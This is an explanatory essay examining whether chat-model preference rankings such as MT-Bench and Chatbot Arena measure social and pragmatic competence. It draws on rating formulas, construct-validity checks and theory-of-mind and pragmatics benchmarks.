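# Do preference scores and chat benchmarks measure the social and pragmatic competence of language models?

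## How chat models are ranked, and what social competence means

Chat models are the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers, buyers and journalists often compare them by preference. A person or another language model picks the better of two answers to the same question, and many such choices are combined into a preference score for each model. Two systems from 2023 established this approach. MT-Bench uses a language model to grade answers to a fixed set of questions. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between two models without knowing their names.

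Social competence means inferring what other people believe, want and feel, and acting on that as the situation requires. This seems different from the ability to win votes. A model may need some social competence to win votes, but it may also win them by being accurate, or just by laying out its answers well.

Suppose a user pastes a job application letter into a chat window and writes, "I've sent this to forty employers since March. Could you check the grammar?" The forty letters hint that nobody has replied, though the user doesn't say so. One answer corrects two commas and a verb, explains each rule under its own heading, adds some proofreading tips and wishes the user luck. Another reads: "I've corrected two commas and a verb below. Has anyone written back? If not, I'd look at the first paragraph, which could go to any company." The first answer is more polished and does everything the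 user asked for, but only the second picks up the hint. A voter might choose either.

### MT-Bench

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote the 80 questions of MT-Bench by hand. There are ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, and two of knowledge, one for the sciences and one for the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. A writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A maths question asks for the value of a cubic function at 2, then for the points where the function is zero. (The answer to the first part is zero, so it gives away one of them.)

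The model under test answers both turns. The judge, a strong language model (GPT-4 in the original work), then reads the conversation, writes a short explanation and grades each answer from 1 to 10. For maths, the judge can also work from a reference solution, because GPT-4 sometimes approved wrong answers to problems it could solve on its own. The final score is the average of 160 grades, two for each question. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training for conversation, scored 2.61.

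The alternative to single grades is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. LLM judges can favour an answer for its position or its length. To reduce the effect of position, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. When they compared pairwise comparison with single grading, they inferred the judge's choice between two answers from the grades it gave them.

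The judge's standard instructions list "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" as factors to consider. Catching the hint about the forty employers could count toward helpfulness, but the polished answer probably wins on depth and level of detail.

### Chatbot Arena and its ratings

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can keep talking to both, then votes for one or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get many different people to use the same grading scale.

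By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so at least about 70% of them ended after one prompt and one pair of answers.

Arena voters have one advantage over the MT-Bench judge because they wrote the prompts themselves. A real job-seeker would know that nobody had replied, and could reward the answer that noticed. But a visitor who made up the letter to test two models isn't waiting for a reply, and might find a question about it off topic. The votes do not record whether the voter had a real problem or was only testing the models.

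To turn votes into a ranking, the site began with the Elo system from chess. If model A leads model B by *d* points, the chance that A wins a vote is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post with which the university group LMSYS launched the site, gives this base-10 curve. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces the site's code, which contains the scale of 400. If A leads by 70 points, the exponent is −70/400, or −0.175, and 10 to that power is about 0.67. Since 1/(1 + 0.67) is about 0.60, A should win about 60% of decided votes. The figure is 50% with no lead and 76% with a lead of 200 points.

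Elo updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits chess because players improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model does not change, and the site holds the whole record of votes, so the operators moved to the Bradley-Terry model, as Arena explained within the site's first year. This model uses the same curve but fits all the ratings at once, by finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely, so the order of the votes no longer matters. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so the 60% is strictly A's wins plus half the ties.

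The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the votes it predicts. Ratings therefore measure which answers people prefer, but not whether people find them good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million Arena votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% of votes to 23.3%. Voters had become harder to please, but the ranking did not reflect this because the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

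### What the designers set out to measure

Zheng and colleagues started from a gap in the older tests, which could miss large differences in how well models converse. LLaMA-7B, a base model, scored 35.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Vicuna-7B, a version of the same model trained on about 3,000 good conversations, scored 37.3. Their MT-Bench scores were much further apart, at 2.74 and 5.95, and anyone who talked to both models would notice the difference.

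MT-Bench was an attempt to capture that difference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes it as a test of "multi-turn conversation and instruction-following ability", and treats human preference as a direct measure of how useful a chatbot is in open-ended conversation. The paper acknowledges that it emphasises helpfulness, largely neglects safety, and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one score. Its stated aims do not include reading a user's state of mind, so anyone who takes a high score as evidence of social skill needs other evidence to support that inference.

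The method became popular because GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer all 80 questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, giving around 3,000 votes. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen judges pick the same answer on a random question. On the first turn, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%. On a sample of 3,000 Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time, leaving out ties. The summary "over 80% agreement, the same as between humans" is accurate for votes without ties.

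Many of the choices were easy, though, because the six models differed widely in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality, and nearly always when they were far apart. Some of the human votes were also not firm. When people who had disagreed with GPT-4 read its explanation, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

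A more recent check used stronger and more closely matched models. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judge set-ups on English Arena prompts answered by twenty recent models. It measured agreement with the human votes using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.17. When the researchers themselves judged 200 prompts again, in French and English, they reached only 0.2. The 85% agreement from 2023 would be a kappa of about 0.7 if chance agreement is taken as one half. The comparison is loose because the 2023 figure leaves out ties, but ties alone are unlikely to explain so large a drop. The judges matched humans better on whole rankings than on single votes. For nine of the ten set-ups, the judge's ranking of the models correlated with the human one at 0.67 to 0.78, with wide margins of error.

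So an LLM judge may still agree with voters roughly as often as another person does, but both rates would be much lower. Agreement shows that the judge can stand in for voters, but it doesn't show what voters reward. If voters rank an answer that caught a hint below one that missed it, a judge that agrees with them perfectly will do the same.

### The rankings in use in late 2026

Chatbot Arena became an independent project called LMArena (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) and is now called Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had 9.24 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. By the formula above, a seven-point lead means winning about 51% of votes. The model in fifteenth place was 34 points behind the leader and should still beat it about 45% of the time. Models ranked near the top therefore differ very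 little in how often people prefer their answers.

Some votes now come from visitors who did not set out to compare two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons since March and has counted those votes since May. These votes follow earlier conversation, which is closer to the conditions in which a hint would matter, but they also lean towards coding and harder prompts. The press treats the ranking as a standard reference. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, calls it one of the two big AI rankings and notes that OpenAI's models do better on standardised tests than in people's votes.

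Researchers who train models rely more on LLM judges, because votes are slow and expensive. Lushtaku and colleagues count four main benchmarks of this type:

- MT-Bench.
- AlpacaEval, which has 805 one-turn instructions and compares each answer with that of a fixed reference model. A later version corrects for length.
- Arena-Hard, 500 difficult English prompts from Chatbot Arena conversations.
- m-Arena-Hard, a machine translation of Arena-Hard into 23 languages.

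MT-Bench is old for the field but still in use. *Instruction Quality Matters* (August 2026) uses it with GPT-4o as the judge, and *LSC-DPO* (October 2026) uses it and AlpacaEval 2 as its two main evaluations. *LSC-DPO* also gives a reason not to treat such benchmarks as interchangeable. It rescored a set of published preference-trained models on Arena-Hard with a newer judge, and all of them scored below the baseline model, which had no preference training, although they had done well on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

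Some arenas are now specialised. *DSArena* (2026) collects blind votes on complete data-analysis reports, and describes two earlier arenas, Copilot Arena for code completions and SciArena for questions about scientific literature.

Preference training uses the same kind of data to adjust the models themselves. Developers collect pairs of answers along with a choice between them, and train a model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will choose, then use an algorithm, often PPO, to train the chat model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones. Because preferences shape both training and rankings, both can miss qualities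 that voters overlook.

### Theory of mind, pragmatics and grounding

Theory of mind (ToM) is the ability to infer beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings, and to use them to predict behaviour or respond to it. Psychologists have long tested it with false-belief stories. For example, Maria puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and while she is away, Tom moves them to a coat pocket. The person being tested is asked where Maria will look when she comes back. To answer "the drawer" rather than "the coat", they have to distinguish where Maria believes the keys are from where they actually are.

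Understanding false beliefs is a small part of social competence. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 multiple-choice questions on 31 abilities, grouped under emotion, desire, intention, knowledge, belief and non-literal communication. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. Mike feels guilty, though most people would expect him to be proud. The right explanation is that his brother works every day, with no free time, to pay for the lessons. To find it, a reader has to work out what Mike knows and what it would mean to him. The example of the forty unanswered letters requires a similar inference.

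Pragmatic competence is the ability to understand and produce what is meant in context, beyond the literal words. For example, if one person asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and the other replies, "I have to work," the reply implies a refusal without stating it. Linguists call this implied meaning an implicature. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, cite this example and give the classic explanation, from the philosopher Paul Grice. Listeners assume that speakers cooperate by being truthful, relevant and clear, and by saying as much as is needed and no more. A remark about work is relevant to the invitation only if work prevents the speaker from coming, so the listener concludes that it does.

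An indirect request works similarly, except that the listener has to infer an action. In one of the test items of Hu and colleagues, a man called Nate is heading for the door when his wife gestures towards a full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" She wants him to take the garbage with him. One of the wrong options is the literal reading, that she is curious about his plans. A model that picks the right option has understood a hint in somebody else's conversation. In a chat, the model is in Nate's position and has to recognize the hint and act on it without a list of options.

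The two abilities overlap, since working out what a speaker means often involves working out what the speaker thinks, but how much they overlap is not settled. Hu and colleagues argue from their results that pragmatic behaviour can emerge in language models without explicitly constructed representations of mental states. Social competence includes both abilities and also acting on what one infers. A model might correctly infer that a user is discouraged and still answer with a page of proofreading tips. Grice's rule about saying no more than is needed can also conflict with a judge's instructions to consider depth and level of detail.

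Much of a conversation consists of grounding acts, which people use to build shared understanding and check that they have it. Clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "right, so the deadline has already passed" are all grounding acts. They matter most when the speaker has left something out. The second answer to the job-seeker contains one, "Has anyone written back?", instead of an assumption that nobody has, and its advice depends on the reply. In a longer conversation, the reply would show whether the question was worth asking, but a voter who decides after one turn has to judge the question without it.

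## What a preference score would have to show to count as a measure

When a voter picks one of the two answers to the job-seeker, the choice depends on the voter as well as on the models. Whether many such choices together measure social competence is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

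The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can check a personality test by looking at the personality directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955. Four years later, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a good test should agree with other tests of the same quality, and should not agree much with tests of different ones. Four of the checks that researchers now use matter most here:

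- Content validity: the items cover the important parts of the quality. A test of social competence needs prompts where the model has to work out what somebody thinks, wants or means, and then act on it.
- Convergent validity: scores agree with other measures of the same quality. Models that win votes should also do well on tests of theory of mind or pragmatics.
- Discriminant validity: scores differ from measures of something else. If votes rank models almost exactly as a maths exam does, the votes may only reflect general ability.
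- Predictive validity: scores predict behaviour that depends on the quality. For example, people who use a highly ranked model should have to correct its misunderstandings less often.

Many language-model benchmarks are published without evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers offered any such evidence, and 35% compared their benchmark with others that measure similar phenomena. The review recommends that benchmarks score each part of a multi-part quality separately. The headline scores of MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena instead combine whatever social competence contributes with accuracy, layout and everything else.

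### What the prompts ask for

Roleplay is the only one of MT-Bench's eight categories that comes close to testing social skill. It has ten of the 80 questions, so it carries an eighth of the weight. If a model improved by two full points on every roleplay answer and stayed the same elsewhere, its overall score would rise by 2/8, or 0.25. That is about a quarter of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the 2023 results.

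Even an eighth is too high an estimate, because playing a character is not the same as reading the other person in the conversation. Questions in other categories occasionally come closer to testing that skill. One knowledge question asks how fiscal and monetary policy work, then asks for the same explanation "like I'm five". Fitting an explanation to a listener is part of social competence, but here the user specifies the listener, so the model doesn't have to infer what the listener needs. Stanford AIMS's *MT-Bench*, a catalogue page for the published grades, classifies the test under reasoning and language understanding, which seems right.

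The results by category do not separate roleplay from the rest either. Zheng and colleagues report roleplay win rates of 67.9% for GPT-4, 60.6% for GPT-3.5, 39.2% for Vicuna-13B and 15.1% for LLaMA-13B. The four models rank in the same order in all seven other categories, including maths and coding. Models that differ this much in general ability would probably rank in this order on almost any test. To find out whether roleplay measures something distinct, we would need to compare models of similar general ability.

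Chatbot Arena is harder to assess because visitors write the prompts. *Chatbot Arena Categories*, an undated post by Li, Chiang and colleagues about models from 2024, describes how the operators sort these prompts by type. The categories included maths, coding, hard prompts, instruction-following, creative writing, long queries and conversations of several turns. None was for personal advice, emotional support or anything else social. One criterion for a hard prompt is that it should be well defined and unambiguous, and such a prompt leaves little to infer about the person who wrote it. The share of hard prompts had been growing since 2023.

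There seems to be no published figure for the share of Arena prompts that require social inference. The nearest category is creative writing, which covers emotional expression and jokes. Li and colleagues report that their automatic classifier agreed with the reference labels on 96.1% of prompts, found 96.6% of the creative writing prompts, and was correct for 66.7% of the prompts it labeled as creative writing. These figures imply that about 8% of the sampled prompts were creative writing.

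A category for social prompts would be hard to define, though. The request about the forty job applications would count as proofreading, and the same kind of hint can appear in a question about code or a tax form. To find such prompts, a classifier would have to recognise what users had left unsaid, which is the ability the score is supposed to measure.

Still, a made-up example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that 5% of prompts contain a hint, that model A catches it and model B doesn't, and that voters then prefer A 80% of the time. On all other prompts the two are equal. A's overall win rate is

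0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.515

which corresponds to a lead of about ten rating points. In November 2026 only seven points separated first place from second, so a social advantage of this size could change who leads. But a slightly clearer layout that won 51.5% of the votes on every kind of prompt would produce the same ten points, and the rating would look no different.

### What a vote can register

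A defender of preference scores could reply that these counts are irrelevant because social skill affects votes on prompts about anything. Users know what they meant, so they notice when a model takes a joke literally, lectures someone who wanted a quick answer, or solves a problem they didn't have. They then vote for the other model, even if they can't explain why. A vote can also reflect tone, timing and how much to say, which are hard to turn into test questions with one right answer. This is roughly why Zheng and colleagues treated preference as a direct measure of usefulness in conversation. With millions of votes, even a small penalty for misreading people should show up in the ratings.

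The argument works best for misreadings that the user can see, such as an answer to the wrong question. An omission is much harder to notice, because the user has to imagine the answer that the model could have given. The job-seeker who gets two neat sets of corrections may never think about the first paragraph of the letter. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, give the example of a model that mistakes a complaint for a statement of fact and so gives information when it should have apologised. They point out that such a response can look appropriate even though the model has misjudged the speaker.

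Arena voters also decide before they see what effect a response has. Someone who asks for help with a message to an estranged brother can judge the draft at once, but will only learn whether the model understood the brother when he replies. An LLM judge scores the draft without seeing his reply, too.

Finally, each vote judges the whole answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that style strongly affects the Arena ranking, since some voters favour detailed or heavily formatted answers. The site offers a version of the ranking that adjusts for style, but a high score could still reflect knowledge, reasoning or accuracy rather than social and pragmatic competence. Voters probably penalise gross misreadings, but it is much less clear that they reward a model for noticing what the user didn't say. That skill may be most of what is left to measure among the top models, which should rarely make gross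 misreadings.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

The convergent check requires another measure of social competence, and most of the candidates are tests of theory of mind. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most of these tests are broken because they rely on an assumption that is safe only for people. Someone who predicts that a friend will be late will normally use the prediction, perhaps by bringing a book, so a psychologist can test the prediction and assume its use. A language model can make the right prediction and then fail to use it.

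Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They measure the literal kind by how often the predictions are wrong. For the functional kind they use regret, which is the reward a model misses by not playing the best strategy against its actual partner. Over *T* rounds,

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed from t = 1 to T

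where rₜ is what the model earns in round *t*, and r*ₜ is what the best strategy would have earned.

Their main example is rock-paper-scissors, played for 100 rounds against an opponent who always makes the same move. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best strategy is to play paper every time, which earns 1 per round. Random play earns 0 on average, so its regret, the shortfall from the best strategy, is 1 per round. When Riemer and colleagues asked Llama-2 70B to predict the opponent's next move, it was right 96.8% of the time. A player who chose the move that beats each prediction would have had a regret of about 0.05 per round. The model's own regret was 0.97, hardly better than random play. Mixtral had the lowest regret of the eight language models, at 0.54, while a simple program that kept a table of past moves had a regret of 0.08.

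Mixing the three moves evenly is a sound strategy against an unknown opponent, since nobody can exploit it, but it makes no sense against one who has played rock fifty times in a row. The models in this experiment are old, and a repeated game is very different from a conversation, so the results are weak evidence about current chat models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still discusses the distinction, calling it the "knowing-doing gap".

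In one respect this criticism favours preference scores. A model in the Arena has to give an answer that suits a real partner, which is closer to functional theory of mind than answering a multiple-choice question about a story. But a vote compares the model with one other model rather than with the best possible response, as regret does, so a model can win even when both miss a hint. Most Arena conversations are also too short for a model to learn much about its partner.

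### What it means to have a theory of mind

Researchers also disagree about what the tests should measure. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, separate three claims people make when they say a model has theory of mind. The weakest is that the model gives the same answers as people. A stronger claim is that it reaches those answers by the same computation. The strongest adds that this computation works like a theory of how mental states cause actions, which can also be used to infer the mental state behind an action.

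They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or a child sees its reflection with a red dot on its forehead. Reaching for its own forehead counts as self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

According to Hu, Sosa and Ullman, this explains much of the conflict in the literature. Studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly show that the models' answers match people's. Those that deny it mostly change the stories slightly, find that the models fail, and infer that they compute their answers differently from people. Both kinds of result can mislead. Developers can raise a model's score by training it on published test items, without changing how it works. An altered story can also be harder for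 reasons unrelated to other minds, so a failure may reflect weak general reasoning.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, test whether GPT-4o has a theory of how minds work. They don't require the theory to resemble the human one, only to be coherent, to work the same way in different settings, and to give explanations that fit its predictions.

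In the first setting, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what Jason believes is inside each and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which one he will open. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he believes the box holds only fruit he dislikes. Over all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's predictions best matched a set of rules that takes beliefs, desires and effort into account, as people do, so they appear to follow a coherent theory.

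The second setting is a film festival. The containers become two screenings, one in five minutes and one in 90, and the fruits become genres. Each case has an exact counterpart in the first setting, so the predictions should match, but they correlated at only 0.48. Muchovej and colleagues also gave GPT-4o an action and asked it to infer the beliefs and desires behind it. Across the two settings, its inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78 and those about desires at 0.18. Even within one setting, the mental states it inferred from an action did not always lead it to predict that action. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social proficiency does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

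This is good evidence that success in one setting need not carry over to another, but the stronger conclusion is less secure. Some of the mismatch could be reasonable, since a sensible person might walk 50 steps for better fruit but not wait an hour and a half for a better film. Muchovej and colleagues also tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and compared it with perfect consistency rather than with the consistency of people.

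Conversation may not need a theory of this kind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a dual-process account in which people seldom reason explicitly about minds, because it takes effort, and rely more on an implicit system. For someone who wants a chat model to understand its users, matching behaviour would be enough if it held up in every situation. But no test can cover every situation, and a single consistent model of other minds would be a reason to expect good behaviour in untested ones.

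### Inferring a mental state and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model uses what it infers about a person. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

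The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. They cover ten kinds of hidden information, including flaws in second-hand goods and the contents of locked phones. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid in every respect.

Every question has two options, so guessing gives 50%. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the 21 models, from the updated results:

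| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A score of 15% on a two-option question is much worse than guessing. GPT-4o usually answers that buying the chips is unreasonable, even though it has just answered that Mary doesn't know about the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When GPT-4o is told to think step by step, its reasoning describes what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake is there, and it predicts a call to animal control. In a chat, the same mistake would be to blame a user for ignoring something they had no way of knowing.

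Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about awareness raised its score from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. The model had the knowledge but didn't use it without a prompt. With the same reminder, GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on judgement. According to Gu and colleagues, people are more consistent across the three questions, but the results include no models from 2026, so they don't show how large the gap is now.

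A follow-up shows how much such scores depend on method. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) ran three small open models on SimpleToM and three other tests. They counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement, whereas Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for the same model. The judgement scores differ by 28 points, probably because the two teams turned the model's output into answers differently.

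The best model also differs across the four tests. Llama-3.1-8B comes last of the three models on SimpleToM, with 51.5% overall, but first on Hi-ToM, which tests beliefs about beliefs, and first on OpenToM, which uses longer stories with several characters. Qwen-2.5-7B leads on SimpleToM and on DynToM, where mental states change over time. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, and on Hi-ToM the top two are less than a point apart. Still, no preference ranking could match the results of all four tests.

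The answer format also affects scores. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scores much higher on Hi-ToM without the multiple-choice options. Its low score with them was therefore at least partly due to the format.

### Pragmatic inference in current models

Tests of pragmatics avoid some of the argument about theory of mind, because a model can use any method to work out what a speaker meant. PILAPS, the test that Cao and colleagues published in November 2026, has 1,886 multiple-choice items in English and Mandarin Chinese, covering eight phenomena that include irony, indirect requests, deceit and humour. Some items are short scenarios written for testing, and others come from dialogue, including longer scenes from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *My Own Swordsman*.

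Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97.5% on the purpose-written English items. In both languages, all eight models did worse on the longer scenes than on the matching written items. Ten native speakers of each language also answered the questions about the scenes. The "maxims" column covers remarks that hint at something by breaking one of Grice's conversational rules.

| Longer scenes, % correct | Humour (En) | Irony (En) | Maxims (En) | Humour (Zh) | Irony (Zh) | Maxims (Zh) |
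|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 23.3 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash, which predates Gemini 4, beat the native speakers on five of the six tasks, although Cao and colleagues had turned off or minimised its built-in reasoning. A general claim that language models cannot understand implied meaning is therefore out of date, at least for picking the right interpretation from a list. The human sample is small, however, with 60 items per language. A model that had seen the scripts in training might also have an advantage. Cao and colleagues replaced the characters' names to make the source harder to recognise, but the dialogue keeps its original wording, and the right answer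 in the humour items is the original punchline.

The mistakes are also informative. In Chinese irony, 76% of the models' errors were literal readings, against 15% of the native speakers' errors, and models leaned towards the literal option more than people did on all six tasks. The 76% figure pools all eight models, so it mostly reflects the weaker ones, which make most of the errors. When Cao and colleagues prompted the models to consider the speaker's mental state, the share of literal errors fell. On the written items, though, some of the errors shifted to other wrong interpretations, so a model can avoid the literal reading and still miss the intended one.

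In PILAPS, as in SimpleToM, the model is an outside observer choosing from a list of options, so a high score does not show that it would notice a hint in the middle of a proofreading request.

### What a weak correlation would mean

Suppose that a researcher compares preference scores with a test of theory of mind and finds a weak correlation. It would be natural to blame the votes, but the cause could be either measure. Part of the reason is random error. By a standard formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman,

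observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If the true correlation is 0.8, the preference score has a reliability of 0.9 and the social test only 0.5, the researcher will observe about 0.54. Nothing would be wrong with the votes in that case.

The formula covers only random error. A perfectly repeatable test can still measure skill with answer options or memory of a television script. A test can also be too easy to separate the strongest models. The best model scores so close to 100% on the written items of PILAPS that a more skilled one could hardly score higher, and a comparison limited to the top of the Arena would include very little variation in scores.

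A strong correlation would need just as careful an interpretation. Li and colleagues found that the Arena's category rankings correlate fairly highly with one another, even creative writing with the technical categories. A model that is better at one thing tends to be better at most others, so a social test would probably correlate with votes even if no voter rewarded social skill. It would be more informative to take models of similar general ability and compare their votes with their scores on several social tests that agree with one another. If the votes didn't follow those scores, the problem would more likely be with the votes than with the tests.

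## Do models that win preference votes also score well on social tests?

In the earliest comparison, models with high preference scores also did well on a social test. Paech (2023) built EQ-Bench to measure emotional intelligence in language models. Each of its 60 questions gives the model a dialogue and has it rate how intensely a character feels each of several emotions. The model scores well if its ratings are close to a set of reference ratings. These scores correlated at 0.94 with Chatbot Arena ratings and at 0.91 with MT-Bench, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Predicting emotions has little to do with layout or level of detail, so the correlation with Arena ratings suggests that voters reward something connected with understanding people.

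However, EQ-Bench correlated even more closely with MMLU (0.97), a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Paech suggests that EQ-Bench may measure some of the same broad intelligence as MMLU. If so, general ability alone could explain why EQ-Bench scores correlate with votes, and the test would fail the check of discriminant validity.

### Holding general knowledge constant

A partial correlation can help separate the two explanations. Some models do better on EQ-Bench than their MMLU scores predict. If voters reward emotional intelligence in particular, those models should also do better in the Arena than their MMLU scores predict.

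Paech does not report this figure, but the paper's appendix contains the scores needed to calculate it. Ten models have results on all four measures: three sizes of Llama-2, Vicuna-33B, two versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Koala and Oasst-Pythia. Among these ten, the correlation is 0.945 between EQ-Bench and the Arena, 0.977 between EQ-Bench and MMLU, and 0.980 between the Arena and MMLU. With MMLU held constant, the correlation between EQ-Bench and the Arena is

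(0.945 − 0.977 × 0.980) / √((1 − 0.977²) × (1 − 0.980²)) = −0.0125 / 0.0424 ≈ −0.29

If EQ-Bench and the Arena were related only through MMLU, we would expect a correlation of about 0.957 (0.977 × 0.980) between them. The actual correlation is slightly lower, so no positive link remains after accounting for MMLU. The same calculation for MT-Bench leaves a correlation of about −0.23.

The partial correlation is too uncertain to show that emotionally intelligent models lose votes. With ten models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.80 to 0.46, which includes both a strong negative link and a moderate positive one. MMLU accounts for about 96% of the variation in these Arena ratings and 95% in EQ-Bench scores, so the partial correlation depends entirely on the small remainders, much of which is probably noise. If EQ-Bench and the Arena had correlated at 0.965 instead of 0.945, the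 partial correlation would have been +0.18. These scores therefore cannot separate social skill from general ability, and the correlation of 0.94 is much weaker evidence than it looks.

The choice of models is part of the problem, because Koala and GPT-4 differ greatly in general ability. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several benchmarks with the Arena on nine models from the Arena's top 30, using Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models. The correlation with the Arena was 0.83 for MT-Bench, 0.56 for MMLU, and 0.37 for GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science.

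These figures are not strictly comparable with Paech's, and nine models is a very small sample. Still, they suggest that general knowledge predicts votes less well when models are closer in ability. Social skill can then affect the ranking more, but so can the length, layout and tone of the responses.

### Advice on personal conflicts

EQ-Bench measures whether a model can name a character's feelings. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) tested what models say to a person with a problem. Twenty language models expanded short handwritten scenarios into 100 first-person dilemmas. In one, the writer has insulted a friend's boyfriend, apologised by letter, and met the friend in the park, where the friend said she needed more time. It ends with "What should I do in this situation?"

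All twenty models answered every dilemma. They then acted as a council of judges, comparing each model's answers with those of a reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B. Zhao and colleagues checked the council's ranking against 1,343 ratings from 102 people recruited online, who compared answers from nine of the models.

The human ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.92 with the council's ranking but at only 0.48 with the Arena's ranking from May 2024. The appendix calls these figures Spearman correlations, while one chart caption labels them Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement. The appendix must be right, because Kendall's tau for nine models with no ties can't be 0.48; the nearest possible values are 0.44 and 0.50.

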